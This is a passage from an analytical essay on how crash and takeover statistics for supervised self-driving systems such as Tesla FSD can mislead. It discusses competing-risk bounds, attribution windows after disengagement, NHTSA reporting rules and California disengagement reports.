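The cause-specific hazard avoids this problem, because needless takeovers remove miles as well as opportunities to crash. It still depends on how many dangerous situations the supervisors catch:

| Fleet, over 10 million miles | Dangerous situations | Takeovers for danger | Engaged crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| Same software, more alert supervisors | 100 | 95 | 5 |
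| Better software, less alert supervisors | 50 | 40 | 10 |

In the second fleet, engaged crashes halve although the software is the same. In the third, the software gets into half as many dangerous situations, but its supervisors relax and catch only 80% of them, so engaged crashes stay at 10. A company that published only the engaged crash rate would report a twofold improvement for the second fleet and none for the third, even though only the third fleet's software improved.

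Adding the takeovers for danger to the engaged crashes gives the right answer in every row. But a real log of the original fleet would contain 990 takeovers, and no one could tell from the order of events which 90 were for danger.

### Tsiatis's theorem

More data of the same kind would not help. Tsiatis (1975), in *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks*, considered an animal exposed to several causes of death and gave it a hypothetical survival time for each. In driving, Y₁ is the distance at which the software would crash if nobody could take over, and Y₂ is the distance at which the supervisor would take over if the software never crashed. The log records only the smaller distance and whether it was for a crash or a takeover.

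Tsiatis proved that any log can be reproduced exactly by a model in which Y₁ and Y₂ are independent. Infinitely many models in which they are dependent also reproduce it, and these can imply very different crash rates for the software alone. A model that assumes independence can therefore fit the log perfectly and still be wrong. Tsiatis noted that researchers were often reassured by such a fit.

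The paper shows how large the error can be with an example of two invented diseases. If only the first disease existed, the true probability of surviving to age t would be exp(−0.1t). In one version of the example, an analyst who assumes independence would instead calculate exp(−0.1t − 0.05t²). At age 4, in arbitrary units, the true probability is 67% and the calculated one is 30%.

In that example, animals that would survive one disease longer tend to die sooner of the other, so assuming independence exaggerates the danger. Under supervision, humans usually take over sooner when the AI would have failed sooner, so assuming independence understates the danger.

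### Peterson's bounds

The log does set limits on the answer. The statistician A. V. Peterson published them in 1976, and Bedford and Meilijson (1997), in *A Characterization of Marginal Distributions of (Possibly Dependent) Lifetime Variables*, restate and refine them. For driving, they are:

P(crash first, by mile t) ≤ P(software alone crashes by mile t) ≤ P(crash or takeover by mile t)

The lower limit assumes that none of the interrupted cars would have crashed by mile t, and the upper limit assumes that all of them would have. For the fleet at 10,000 miles, the limits are 0.63% and 63%.

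The limits are easier to interpret as rates. If none of the 990 takeovers prevented or preceded a crash, the software would have crashed 10 times in 10 million miles, or once per million. If all of them did, it would have crashed 1,000 times, or 100 times per million. Bedford and Meilijson show that if the observed crash rate, the takeover rate and the software's own crash rate are all constant, the software's own rate can be anywhere from the observed crash rate up to, but not including, the combined rate of crashes and takeovers. The true rate of 10 per million miles lies within this hundredfold range. Ten times as many miles would give more precise estimates of the two limits but would not narrow the range between them.

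### Information that narrows the range

The most useful data to add is the reason for each takeover. Suppose supervisors' notes show that 800 of the 990 takeovers were for lunch, fuel or a change of route, and that the software could have driven on safely. There could then have been at most 200 crashes, so the upper limit falls from 100 to 20 per million. If simulations also show that 50 of the other 190 takeovers prevented a crash, the lower limit rises from 1 to 6 per million. Both new limits are reliable only if the individual takeovers were judged correctly.

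A company could also measure how often its supervisors take over in dangerous situations. If they took over in 90% of staged hazards on a closed track, dividing the engaged crash rate by the remaining 0.1 would give 10 per million. The result is sensitive to small errors in the takeover rate, since 85% would give 6.7 and 95% would give 20. Supervisors may also be more alert on a test track than on their daily commute.

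Engineers face the same problem when maintenance crews replace parts before they break. *Statistical Modelling and Inference for Component Failure Times Under Preventive Maintenance* (Lindqvist and Langseth, 2004) assumes that a part gives some sign before it fails and that the crew's chance of noticing the sign does not depend on the part's age. Under this assumption, called random signs censoring, the failures that crews miss are a fair sample of all failures, including those they prevented. The assumption also implies that replacements should tend to come earlier than failures, which analysts can check.

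Their two data sets passed the check. One covers 369 aircraft radios, of which 218 had confirmed failures and 107 worked when technicians tested them after removal. The other has 78 records of a mechanical component, with 12 critical failures and 29 less serious ones that count as preventive maintenance. Lindqvist and Langseth also estimated how the crews' alertness changed with a part's age. Removing a part later wastes less of its useful life, and their rough first estimates imply that, on average, early removals came at about 83% of the mean lifetime for the radios and 41% for the component.

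The method's accuracy depends on knowing the reason for each takeover. An analyst who applied it to all 990 takeovers in the fleet would count each as a prevented failure and get a rate of 100 per million, the upper limit. Applying it only to the 90 takeovers for danger, and treating the other 900 as independent censoring, would give the correct rate of 10 per million. A similar doubt applies to the radios that worked when tested, because some of them may have been removed needlessly.

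Assumptions about the shape of the hazard can also help. Bedford and Meilijson describe components that fail at a constant rate of one per year, and an inspector who somehow removes at the start all those that would fail in their first year. Peterson's bounds allow an average lifetime between 1 and 7.38 years. If the rate is known to be constant, it can be calculated from the later failures, which fixes the average lifetime at one year. The gain was smaller with limited data. In simulations with 1,000 components, their method gave an average lower limit of 0.29 failures per year, compared with 0.12 from Peterson's bound and a true rate of 1. A constant rate is also hard to defend for driving on the road.

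Measured conditions such as weather or traffic also provide information. *The identifiability of the competing risks model* (1989) gives assumptions under which Tsiatis's result no longer holds for two standard families of models once such conditions are included. In one, each condition multiplies the hazard by a fixed factor, and in the other, it stretches or compresses the time to failure. If the model is right, the analyst can then determine the software's crash rate from the log without assuming independence, but must instead assume how conditions affect danger.

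### Tesla's inference from two falling rates

Tesla combines crashes and takeovers in its European dossier to argue that FSD is becoming safer even as drivers rely on it more. It states that collision rates are falling "despite increased fleet mileage and decreased disengagement rates." *Tesla opens its FSD Supervised evidence dashboard* (Alvarez, 2026) reports that the evidence supports an application for EU-wide approval, with a committee vote scheduled for October 6, 2026.

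Collision rates did fall on roads other than highways. Tesla compares January to October 2024 with the same months of 2025. Major collisions, in which an airbag or similar restraint deployed, fell by 40% per FSD mile on arterial roads and by 43% on both urban collectors and local roads. Only the change on urban collectors was statistically significant on its own. The three road types combined had 77 major collisions in 134 million miles in the 2024 period and 240 in 706 million miles in the 2025 period, a statistically significant 41% drop in the rate. Minor collision rates fell by similar percentages, and the drop was significant on each of the three road types. On highways, the major collision rate rose by 17%, which is well within the range of chance.

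Evidence for the other half of the argument is missing. Tesla refers readers to Study 4 of the dossier for the disengagement rates, but that study only compares driver fatigue on highways. The dossier has no fleet-wide disengagement rate for either year.

Tesla's dossier counts interventions in scripted tests on routes through six European cities. Between June and November 2025, Tesla's safety drivers failed the software in 2,267 of 233,021 tests, or about 1%. Tesla does not divide these results by month or software version, so they show no trend, but they do illustrate Peterson's bounds. Tesla reports no safety-critical events in the tests, but a test counts as failed when the driver judged it necessary to intervene for safety or to prevent a traffic violation. From the counts alone, anywhere from none to all of the failed tests could have ended in a safety-critical event if the driver had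 not intervened. Tesla's "safety-critical pass rate" of 100% suggests that it thought none would have, but the dossier does not explain how Tesla reached that conclusion.

Some owners report their disengagements to the FSD Community Tracker website. According to the blog post *The Tracker Shows a Collapse*, the reported distance between critical disengagements appeared to rise about twentyfold with version 14.1 of the software, then fell almost to version 13 levels with version 14.2 and stayed low through 14.3. These swings are weak evidence about the software, because volunteers decide which disengagements are critical and the mix of volunteers can change with every release. The swings also came too late to explain the drop in collisions, because Tesla's European test cars moved to version 14 only around October 2025, when the collision data end.

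Even if Tesla published a falling disengagement rate, the rate would not support its conclusion. Suppose the hypothetical fleet's supervisors learn which situations the software handles well. They take over in 95 of the 100 dangerous situations instead of 90, and needless takeovers fall from 900 to 400. Total takeovers fall by half, from 990 to 495, and engaged crashes fall from 10 to 5. If six crashes still happen within five seconds of a takeover, the crash count under Tesla's attribution window falls from 16 to 11. Both of the rates that Tesla cites improve without any change to the software.

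Peterson's bounds lead to the same conclusion. The possible range for the software alone moves from 1–100 crashes per million miles to 0.5–50, and almost all of the new range lies inside the old one. These counts alone would prove an improvement only if the new upper limit were below the old lower limit. That would require fewer than 10 crashes and takeovers combined in 10 million miles, down from 1,000.

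A fall in both the collision rate and the disengagement rate would still be informative. If only the collision rate had fallen, drivers might have been rescuing the software more often. A falling disengagement rate makes that less likely but does not rule it out, because takeovers for danger can rise while total takeovers fall, as in the example. Tesla's inference would be sound if crashes and takeovers for danger both fell on comparable roads, since together they add up to the dangerous situations the software got into.

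Several other explanations would remain for a joint fall:

- **Driver confidence.** Tesla itself writes that drivers are becoming more comfortable with FSD, which could reduce takeovers by itself.
- **Easier driving.** The highway share of FSD miles fell from 68% to 63% between 2024 and 2025, so a move towards highways cannot explain the improvement. Tesla acknowledges, however, that it cannot adjust the fleet data for traffic density, weather, time of day or the complexity of the situation, and these may have changed within each type of road.
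- **Emergency braking.** In 2025, automatic emergency braking activated about 67,000 times while FSD was in use, compared with about 1,500 major and minor collisions. An improvement in emergency braking could reduce collisions even if FSD drove no better.
- **Missing data.** The Office of Senator Ed Markey published a letter that criticises Tesla for relying on incomplete automated telemetry. Gaps in the data would distort the trend only if they grew or shrank between the two years.

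Better software probably explains at least part of the 41% drop, especially since the collision rate of manually driven Teslas with active safety features changed much less. But the rate depends on both the software and the driver, so drivers may also have contributed to the drop.

The same problem arises in other fleets. Khattak and colleagues found that disengagements of Californian test vehicles fell by an estimated 8% as the technology matured. The researchers treat disengagements as part of the vehicles' safe performance, so a decrease is an improvement only if takeovers still happen when they are needed.

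### Vigilance when failures are rare

In the original fleet, a dangerous situation arises once every 100,000 miles. A driver who covers 12,000 engaged miles a year would meet one about every eight years, or every 17 years if the software became twice as good. Such a driver gets almost no practice at taking over, and years of uneventful driving suggest that it won't be necessary. If the software improved tenfold but supervisors stopped intervening, the fleet would still have 10 engaged crashes, because the improvement would only make up for the lost interventions.

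The evidence on whether real drivers relax in this way is mostly indirect. NHTSA found that Autopilot had a weak system for keeping drivers engaged. In December 2023, Tesla recalled all its models with any version of Autopilot and acknowledged that the system's controls may not be enough to prevent misuse. However, NHTSA drew on an investigation of crashes, which over-represent drivers who were not paying attention.

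The figures in Tesla's dossier are more favourable. FSD made 513 million lane changes in North America between October and December 2025, and the car had warned the driver about inattention in the seven seconds before only 2.5% of them. On highways, the monitoring system detected 0.44 fatigue events per 1,000 miles with FSD and 1.34 in manual driving. Tesla also tracked where drivers of its European test cars looked in the five seconds before crossing a lane line. Before moves to the right, 92% made at least one relevant check with FSD, compared with 81% in manual driving. For moves to the left, the figures were 92% and 91%.

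These results count against the idea that drivers routinely stop watching, but they do not measure how well drivers catch failures, since someone can look at the road and still react too late. The gaze data come from Tesla's engineering vehicles, although the company says that drives with untrained drivers gave consistent results. A glance at the car's screen counted as a relevant check. Drivers can also anticipate a lane change, whereas catching a failure may depend on noticing a pedestrian whom the software has missed on an otherwise uneventful street.

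More importantly, each of these measurements covers a single period in 2025, so they cannot show whether drivers became more or less watchful as the collision rate fell between 2024 and 2025. To find out how vigilance responds to better software, Tesla would have to follow the same drivers over several releases and measure how often they react in time when the software makes a mistake.

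## The attribution window: how long after a takeover harm still counts

When a driver takes over too late to avoid a crash, the attribution window determines whether the crash still counts against the system. With a window of w seconds, a crash that begins at time c counts if the system was engaged at any moment between c − w and c.

With w = 0, a crash counts only if the system was engaged at impact, as it was in 10 of the hypothetical fleet's 20 crashes. Tesla's five-second window raises the count to 16, and NHTSA's 30-second window to 19.

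Results under the zero-second rule depend on how a car's controls work. In the ADAS-TO recordings of Level 2 driving, Wang and Zhou found that 65.6% of takeovers with braking or steering began while the system was still engaged. The median gap between the driver's first action and the disengagement was 0.08 seconds, but cars differ in which driver actions disengage the system. Braking usually does, while pressing the accelerator may only override it briefly.

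Suppose two cars run identical software, and both drivers brake half a second before hitting a stopped truck. One car turns the software off at the first touch of the brake pedal, and the other only when the driver presses a button. Only the second car's crash counts against the software with a zero-second window, but both crashes count with a one-second window.

### NHTSA's 30-second rule

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) defines "engaged" unusually broadly. The definition covers any attempt to hand control to the automation from 30 seconds before the crash began until it ended, even if the car rejected the attempt, the attempt was aborted or the transfer was still under way. If a driver pressed the button 20 seconds before a crash, got no response and steered by hand throughout, the crash would still appear in the federal data.

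NHTSA has changed the definition of "engaged" before, in the second amendment to its Standing General Order, which took effect in May 2023 (Walters and Watkins, 2023, *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes*).

The third amendment, in force since June 16, 2025, kept the 30-second window but changed which crashes companies must report. A Level 2 crash now qualifies if someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag deploys, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. Previously, it also qualified if a vehicle had to be towed away, but NHTSA kept that criterion only for automated driving systems, its term for Levels 3 to 5.

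For those systems, companies must also report crashes likely to have caused more than $1,000 of property damage. Below that amount, a crash qualifies only if the automated vehicle was the only one involved or hit another vehicle or object. A drop in reports after June 2025 could therefore result from the new criteria, even though the window is the same.

The order runs for three years from its issue in April 2025. NHTSA also needs separate approval from the Office of Management and Budget, which reviews the information federal agencies collect from the public. Without a valid approval number, companies would not have to respond. The previous approval, from March 2023, lasted three years, and in March 2026 NHTSA gave notice that it would seek three more.

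NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a follow-up notice scheduled for publication on May 26, responded to 14 public comments and left the order unchanged. NHTSA said the 30-second window allows for the time it takes to pass control between human and machine, and for "mode confusion", in which a driver misunderstands what the automation is doing. It added that a different window would make new reports harder to compare with old ones, and invited more research on the window's length.

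NHTSA has also planned for some time to make the order a permanent regulation. Honigman's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements for Automated Driving*, a law firm alert written before the 2025 amendment, predicted a proposal that November and reported that NHTSA might require companies to disclose their fleet sizes and mileage. Another law firm, Sidley, found that the proposal was still on the Department of Transportation's spring 2025 agenda.

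As of its May 2026 notice, NHTSA was still planning the rule and had not published a proposal. It also declined to add mileage to the existing order, which it described as an early-warning mechanism not designed for comparing technologies.

### Crashes that follow a disengagement

Espeland (2026), in *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)*, a NHTSA presentation from February 2026, gives some idea of how many crashes a shorter window would leave out. NHTSA analysts reviewed 1,493 crashes from July 2021 to June 2025 in which an automated driving system had been engaged within the previous 30 seconds. For three types of crash, Espeland separated cases with a safety driver by the state of the system at impact:

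| Crash type, safety driver present | Engaged | Intentionally disengaged | "Not engaged" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontal impact with an object, person or parked vehicle | 21 | 10 | 7 |
| Sideswipe between vehicles going the same way | 30 | 24 | 7 |
| Backing and similar | 19 | 8 | 6 |
| Total | 70 | 42 | 20 |

Espeland does not define the last category. Every crash in the review involved an engagement in the preceding 30 seconds, so these 20 cars had presumably left automated mode without a deliberate takeover or had rejected an attempt to engage. Intentional disengagements made up 42 of the 132 crashes (32%), or 42 of 112 (38%) if these 20 are excluded. A zero-second window would count only 70 of the 132.

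The three types are not representative of all crashes because they leave out, for example, rear-end collisions, the most common type. Totals for all light-vehicle crashes can be estimated from a chart that gives rounded percentages by year. About 400 crashes had a safety driver present, and about 88 of these (22%) followed an intentional disengagement. Roughly 270 happened with the system engaged, so a zero-second window would leave out about a third of the crashes that a 30-second window includes.

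The crashes it would leave out are also more often ones in which the automated vehicle did the striking. When the automated vehicle sideswiped another, the system was engaged in one case and intentionally disengaged in eight, with one unexplained. When another vehicle sideswiped the automated one, the system was engaged in 29 cases and intentionally disengaged in 16, with six unexplained. Adding the backing crashes gives 15 cases in which the automated vehicle did the striking, and the system was engaged in only two of them. It was engaged in 47 of the 79 cases in which the other vehicle did the striking.

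A zero-second count would therefore exclude most of the crashes in which the automated vehicle ran into someone else. In some of these, the test driver may have taken over because the software was already steering towards the other vehicle. In others, the driver's own manoeuvre may have caused the collision, as in Waymo's motorcycle crash in Mountain View. The numbers are small, and the categories do not distinguish between these two explanations.

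Espeland quotes a narrative that shows how hard it can be to attribute a crash to either the software or the operator. An automated car stopped in a parking lot because another vehicle was backing up. When that vehicle came closer, the operator took over and reversed, but the other driver kept coming, hit the front of the car and left. Counting the crash against either one would be misleading, because the software had stopped and the operator had tried to get away.

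Espeland stresses that the presentation makes no safety claims. It also omits the number of seconds between disengagement and impact, so readers cannot calculate how many of the crashes would fall inside Tesla's five-second window. Companies did not have to report crashes that happened 40 seconds after a takeover, so readers cannot count those either.

The question matters less for robotaxis as test drivers disappear. Cars without a safety driver accounted for 5% of the light-vehicle crashes in the 2021 data and 89% in the 2025 data. Under the 2025 amendment, companies no longer have to report many minor collisions in which another vehicle hits the automated one. In Espeland's tables, the system was usually engaged in those kinds of collisions, so the share of reported crashes that follow a takeover could rise even if the crashes themselves did not change.

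### How long danger lasts after a takeover

ADAS-TO includes takeovers that ended safely and follows each car for ten seconds after the disengagement, so it shows more of what happens once a person has control than crash reports do.

Wang and Zhou looked at 2,031 cases in which the car was closing on the vehicle ahead when the system disengaged. They measured time-to-collision, the gap divided by the closing speed. In 78.5% of the cases, the lowest time-to-collision in the five seconds after disengagement was below the lowest in the five seconds before. In cases where the driver braked, the average time-to-collision reached its minimum about 1.2 seconds after disengagement.

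Much of the danger recorded after a takeover was already developing before it, so that danger does not show that people drove worse than the software. If neither vehicle changes speed, time-to-collision falls by one second every second, and it keeps falling after a takeover until the driver has braked hard enough. This is a good reason to reject the zero-second rule, under which the software would get no blame for an approach it had begun before the driver had to take over.

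Wang and Zhou also measured how long the conflicts lasted. They considered a conflict resolved once, for at least a second, time-to-collision was back to its level before the takeover or the car was no longer closing on the other vehicle. The median conflict lasted 2.1 seconds, and an estimated 75.5% were resolved within five seconds. Both figures are uncertain because, as described earlier, the recording sometimes lost the vehicle ahead.

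An unresolved conflict is still far from a crash. Time-to-collision assumes constant speeds, and a driver who brakes is changing them. Wang and Zhou give the relation as:

change in time-to-collision per second = −1 + (gap × relative deceleration) ÷ closing speed²

A car 30 metres behind another and gaining on it at 3 metres per second has a time-to-collision of 10 seconds. If the driver brakes gently, reducing the closing speed by 0.2 metres per second every second, time-to-collision falls to about 8.7 seconds before rising, and the car stops closing after 15 seconds with 7.5 metres to spare. In Wang and Zhou's comparison this would count as a worsening after takeover, and the conflict would still be unresolved at five seconds, although the driver was never close to crashing.

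The 323 safety-critical takeovers that reviewers labelled as rapid closing were more serious. In 40% of them, time-to-collision fell below two seconds after the takeover. But the data can't show what share of conflicts would end in a crash, or when. They suggest five seconds covers the worst part of most approaches to a vehicle ahead. They give little guidance on the period from five to 30 seconds, because Wang and Zhou stopped following the conflicts at five seconds and studied only one kind of danger.

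### Tesla's reason for five seconds

Tesla says its window allows for "the time required for drivers to recognize potential hazards and take manual control". Koopman objects that drivers can need much longer than five seconds to notice and respond to an unexpected danger. He argues that Tesla's choice leaves crashes out of the calculation, and that a 30-second window would probably include more crashes to which FSD may have contributed.

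Koopman must be right about the direction, since a longer window can only add crashes to the count. How many it adds depends on what ended the engagement. A driver who takes 12 seconds to notice a stalled truck usually leaves FSD on for those 12 seconds. Tesla's window starts when the driver then brakes and disengages FSD, so a crash with the truck two seconds later falls within it.

A slow reaction can push a crash outside the window when the system disengages first, or when the driver switches it off without realising. In a 2017 study by Eriksson and Stanton, which Wang and Zhou cite, people took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take over in situations that were not critical. If a system gave up control at the start of the longest delay, the car might have nobody properly in charge for much longer than five seconds, though the delay would still fit inside NHTSA's 30-second window.

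NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), from the agency's investigation of Autopilot, describes 55 crashes in which the driver seems to have accidentally turned off Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that steers, by moving the wheel. The cruise control stayed on, so the car kept its speed but no longer held its lane. In 43 of the 55 cases, the crash came less than five seconds after the driver overrode the steering. A five-second window starting at the override would therefore miss up to 12 of the crashes, or 22%.

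The window would miss far fewer crashes of the most common type, in which the front of the Tesla hit something in its path. NHTSA could identify the driver's response in 135 incidents. In 82% of these, the driver braked less than one second before impact or not at all, and in 78% the driver steered that late or not at all. Drivers who react that late, or not at all, rarely end the engagement more than five seconds before a crash.

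The investigators started from crashes in which someone had alleged that Autopilot was in use during or leading up to the crash. A driver who had been steering by hand for 20 seconds might not think to mention Autopilot, so the sample probably under-represents late crashes. The sample also predates most of today's FSD driving, which takes place on city streets as well as highways. Tesla's window seems to capture most crashes linked to a recent disengagement, but a meaningful number could still occur between five and 30 seconds afterward.

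Tesla could answer the question with its own data. It must already report to NHTSA any severe crash that happens within 30 seconds of FSD use, so it could publish its crash counts for both windows. Outsiders cannot easily do this because, as Koopman notes, Tesla redacts relevant information from the public versions of its reports.

### Does Autopilot switch off to avoid blame?

A more serious accusation is that Autopilot switches off just before impact, which lets Tesla say the system was not in use during the crash. The accusation spread in June 2022, when NHTSA reported late switch-offs in 16 crashes with emergency and road-maintenance vehicles. Futurism wrote that the finding cast doubt on the supposedly exonerating crash reports that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, liked to circulate.

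The late switch-offs are real, but they would have little effect on counts that use a five-second or 30-second window. Across the 16 crashes, the average time between switch-off and impact was below one second, so the 16 intervals add up to less than 16 seconds. At most three of them can have lasted over five seconds, and none can have lasted 30. Tesla's five-second rule would therefore include at least 13 of the crashes, and NHTSA's 30-second rule would include all 16. The switch-offs matter only if someone counts just the crashes in which Autopilot was engaged at impact, or tells the public that it was off when the car crashed.

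There is also no good evidence of a motive. In its 2022 summary and 2024 findings, NHTSA neither explained why Autopilot disengaged nor accused Tesla of designing it to do so to escape blame. NHTSA reported that forward collision warnings activated in most of the 16 crashes and that automatic emergency braking intervened in about half. The cars had therefore often detected the obstacle before impact, and Autopilot may have disengaged because it could not handle the situation.

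The larger safety problem is that a driver can do almost nothing with less than a second's notice. In the crashes with video, the emergency scene would have been visible for an average of eight seconds before impact. Yet in nine of the 11 cars with detailed data, Autopilot gave no alert about the driver's attention until the last minute before the crash, and in four of those nine it gave none at all during its final period of use before the crash.

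NHTSA eventually concluded that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive, a problem that lay more in those eight seconds than in the final second. NHTSA's *EA22002 Close Resume* records that the agency closed the case after Tesla's recall.

### Late harm and coincidental harm

A window longer than 30 seconds may catch more of the harm, but it can also count crashes that followed the takeover only by coincidence. Someone who turns off the automation, drives home by hand and hits a gatepost an hour later has probably had an ordinary human accident.

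The expected number of coincidental crashes is easy to calculate:

coincidental crashes = number of takeovers × distance driven during the window × human crash rate

The hypothetical fleet had 990 takeovers. At 30 mph, a car covers a quarter of a mile in 30 seconds, so the 30-second windows after all the takeovers contain about 250 miles of human driving. If people crash twice per million miles, the windows would add about 0.0005 coincidental crashes to the fleet's 19. The window would have to include about 17 hours of driving after each takeover to add one coincidental crash across the fleet.

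The more often takeovers happen, the more crashes fall inside the windows by coincidence. If the same fleet had a takeover every 10 miles, it would have a million takeovers, and the 30-second windows would contain 250,000 miles. Coincidence would add about 0.5 crashes, which is still small next to 19.

But the calculation assumes that driving after a takeover is as safe as human driving in general. People often take over at junctions, where driving is harder whoever does it, and most of the takeovers in ADAS-TO were for planned turns, lane changes and stops. If the human crash rate in such places were ten times the average, coincidence would add five crashes to the nine that already fell within 30 seconds of a takeover. An analyst would then need the crash rate for people driving by hand in similar places rather than a national average.

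With such a baseline, an analyst can estimate how long the window should be by calculating the crash rate for each second after a takeover and finding when it falls back to the rate for comparable manual driving. In the fleet, six crashes happened in the first five seconds, over about 41 miles in total, and three more happened between five and 30 seconds, over another 206 miles. Even the lower, later rate is thousands of times the human average, so a five-second window is too short for this fleet.

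An excess of crashes after takeovers does not prove that the software was at fault, because a takeover can itself cause a crash. A regulator looking for defects can tolerate this uncertainty because investigators can examine each case. Of the 956 Autopilot crashes it reviewed in EA22-002, NHTSA set aside 377: 165 because another vehicle was at fault, 131 because the evidence was inconclusive, and 81 because Autopilot was unrelated to the crash or not fully engaged. A company that publishes a rate without such a review has no comparable way to remove irrelevant cases.

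Drug trials face a similar choice when a patient stops treatment. Researchers usually keep counting adverse events for a set period after the last dose, often 30 days, and for longer if the drug leaves the body slowly and can go on causing harm. A common rule of thumb is to count for five half-lives, after which about 3% of the drug remains. That is 10 days for a drug with a half-life of two days and 15 weeks for one with a half-life of three weeks.

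Some effects of driving software last after a takeover. The driver inherits the car's speed, position and distance from other vehicles, and may need time to understand the situation. ADAS-TO suggests that a dangerous approach usually ends within seconds, while the experiments on takeover times suggest that a driver's confusion could last longer. Faulty code from a software agent may do no visible damage for days or weeks, so an attribution window suited to driving would miss that damage.

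In a randomised trial, researchers also follow the patients on placebo for the same period after their last dose, so coincidental heart attacks appear in both groups and largely cancel out. Traffic statistics lack this comparison, but analysts could imitate it by comparing the 30 seconds after each takeover with 30 seconds of ordinary manual driving on the same stretch of road. They would still have to allow for drivers taking over because something was already going wrong.

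### Crashes that move to the manual group

Companies often compare crashes under automation with crashes in the same cars when people drive them. A short attribution window can move crashes from the automated group to the manual group, because a crash that happens after the window closes is counted as manual if a person was driving at impact.

Suppose the hypothetical fleet's cars also cover 10 million miles by hand and have 20 crashes that have nothing to do with the system. Together with the 20 crashes that happened during or after automated driving, this makes 40 in every row of the table:

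| Window | System crashes | Manual crashes | Manual rate ÷ system rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engaged at impact | 10 | 30 | 3.0 |
| 5 seconds | 16 | 24 | 1.5 |
| 30 seconds | 19 | 21 | 1.1 |
| No limit | 20 | 20 | 1.0 |

With a zero-second window, the company could announce that its system was three times safer than a human driver. If all the crashes that followed a failed takeover counted against the system, the two would appear equally safe.

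Tesla relies on this kind of comparison between FSD and its own manually driven cars, calling it the "most direct and statistically valid" one available because both groups use the same vehicles and telemetry. Those are real advantages over a comparison with the average American car. But a crash six seconds after a driver switches off FSD falls outside Tesla's window and presumably is counted in the manual group.

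The transfer has less effect on the manual crash rate when the manual group is very large. Tesla says its manually driven US fleet covers more than 30 billion miles a year, about 16 times the distance Hardware 4 cars drove on FSD in North America in 2025. If the hypothetical fleet had 150 million manual miles and 300 unrelated crashes, moving 10 more crashes into that group would raise its rate by only 3%. The zero-second window would still make the system look about twice as safe as manual driving, almost entirely because it removed half of the system's 20 crashes from the system's record.

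If a crash 20 seconds after a takeover counts against the system, the miles driven in those seconds should also count in the system's denominator, not the manual group's. For the original fleet, this adds about 250 miles to 10 million, a negligible change. With a takeover every 10 miles it adds 2.5%, and with one every mile, as might happen in difficult city traffic, it adds 25%. At 25%, 20 crashes in 10 million miles would give a rate of 2 per million miles without the adjustment and 1.6 with it.

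Leaving out those miles makes the system look more dangerous than it is, so this error works against the company, unlike choosing a short window. The correction must also avoid counting distance twice. If the driver switches the system back on after 10 seconds, the next 20 seconds already count as engaged exposure.

Dividing NHTSA's crash counts by a company's engaged miles would create the same mismatch. The counts include crashes up to 30 seconds after a disengagement, but engaged miles stop accumulating when the system disengages. A crash after a rejected attempt to switch the system on may add to the count without adding any engaged miles.

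## Which takeovers prevented a failure

An attribution window matters only if a crash follows the takeover, and most takeovers end without one. Some of these takeovers prevented a crash, and the others made no difference to safety. An analyst who could tell them apart could add the prevented crashes to the failure rate. Otherwise, the analyst can only put wide bounds on that rate.

### Four kinds of takeover

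A driver averts harm by braking for a pedestrian the software has missed. The same braking is precautionary if the software had seen the pedestrian and was about to stop anyway. A takeover is planned if the driver's reason has nothing to do with danger, such as the end of a shift. A few takeovers cause harm, as when Waymo's test driver in Mountain View moved into the path of a motorcyclist.

These differences depend on two outcomes, only one of which ever happens:

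| Outcome with the takeover | Outcome if the software had kept control | Effect of the takeover |
|---|---|---|
| No crash | Crash | Averted harm |
| No crash | No crash | None (precautionary or planned) |
| Crash | No crash | Caused harm |
| Crash | Crash | Came too late, though it may have changed the severity |

A log contains only the first column. In the hypothetical fleet, 980 of the 990 takeovers ended without a crash. Of these, 80 averted one and 900 did not, but all 980 can look alike in the log: someone pressed the brake, the system switched off and the car hit nothing. The second column is a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened without the takeover. Better sensors can't record that, because the software stops driving when the human takes over.

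A driver's notes can show whether a takeover was planned or precautionary, since that depends on the driver's reasons, but not whether it prevented harm. A driver can sincerely fear harm that would not have happened. A planned takeover can also keep a failure from being seen, as when someone brakes for a red light that a Level 2 system would have ignored.

Failures also come in forms other than crashes. Seegert, Oefinger and colleagues (2026), in *Disengagement Analysis and Field Tests*, drove a research van running the open-source driving software Autoware for 236 km in ordinary traffic and sorted its 30 unplanned takeovers into five categories:

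- The takeover prevented a highly probable accident or a similar serious hazard.
- The software was misbehaving but would probably have recovered.
- The takeover only prevented a traffic violation.
- The van had stopped safely and could not work out how to continue.
- The software was driving safely and legally, so the takeover was unnecessary.

Six takeovers were unnecessary. Eight freed a van that was stuck, usually behind parked vehicles, and three stopped a van from running a red light. Most of the other 13 happened because the software lost track of an object it had already detected. In one case the object was a bus directly ahead, and the van began to accelerate toward it.

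### California's disengagement reports

California has allowed companies to test automated cars with a driver on its roads since 2014. According to the California State Assembly's hearing paper *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), companies with a testing permit had to report every year how far their cars had driven in autonomous mode, when the driver or system had to disengage it, and why. Researchers have studied these disengagement reports going back to 2014.

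Companies had to report only some takeovers to the state. Under the old rule, set out in the California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, a disengagement counted if the technology had failed or if safe operation required the test driver to take control immediately, so planned takeovers were exempt. For the rest, each company had to decide whether safety had required the takeover, which meant judging what would have happened without it. One company could report every takeover by an uneasy driver, while another reported only those where its engineers later concluded that the car would have hit something.

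Seegert and colleagues cite a review in which published rates ranged from 2 disengagements per 10,000 miles to 3 per mile, a 15,000-fold difference. Much of that must reflect differences in software and roads, but researchers they cite also criticised the reports for inconsistency and an ambiguous definition.

The van's apparent reliability can more than double depending on which of its 30 takeovers a company counts. Counting all of them gives one disengagement every 8 km. Leaving out the six unnecessary ones gives one every 10 km. A company could also argue that safety did not require a takeover when the van was standing still, which removes another eight and gives one every 15 km. If it then dropped the three takeovers at red lights because the annotator saw no immediate physical danger, the figure would be one every 18 km.

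Journalists and companies often turned the reports into miles per disengagement, a figure that makes a fleet look better when its supervisors are reluctant to take over. Suppose the hypothetical fleet reports only its 90 takeovers in dangerous situations, or one every 111,000 miles. If supervisors took over in only 45 of the 100 dangerous situations, with the same success rate as before, the figure would double to 222,000 miles. But they would prevent only 40 crashes instead of 80, so total crashes would triple from 20 to 60.

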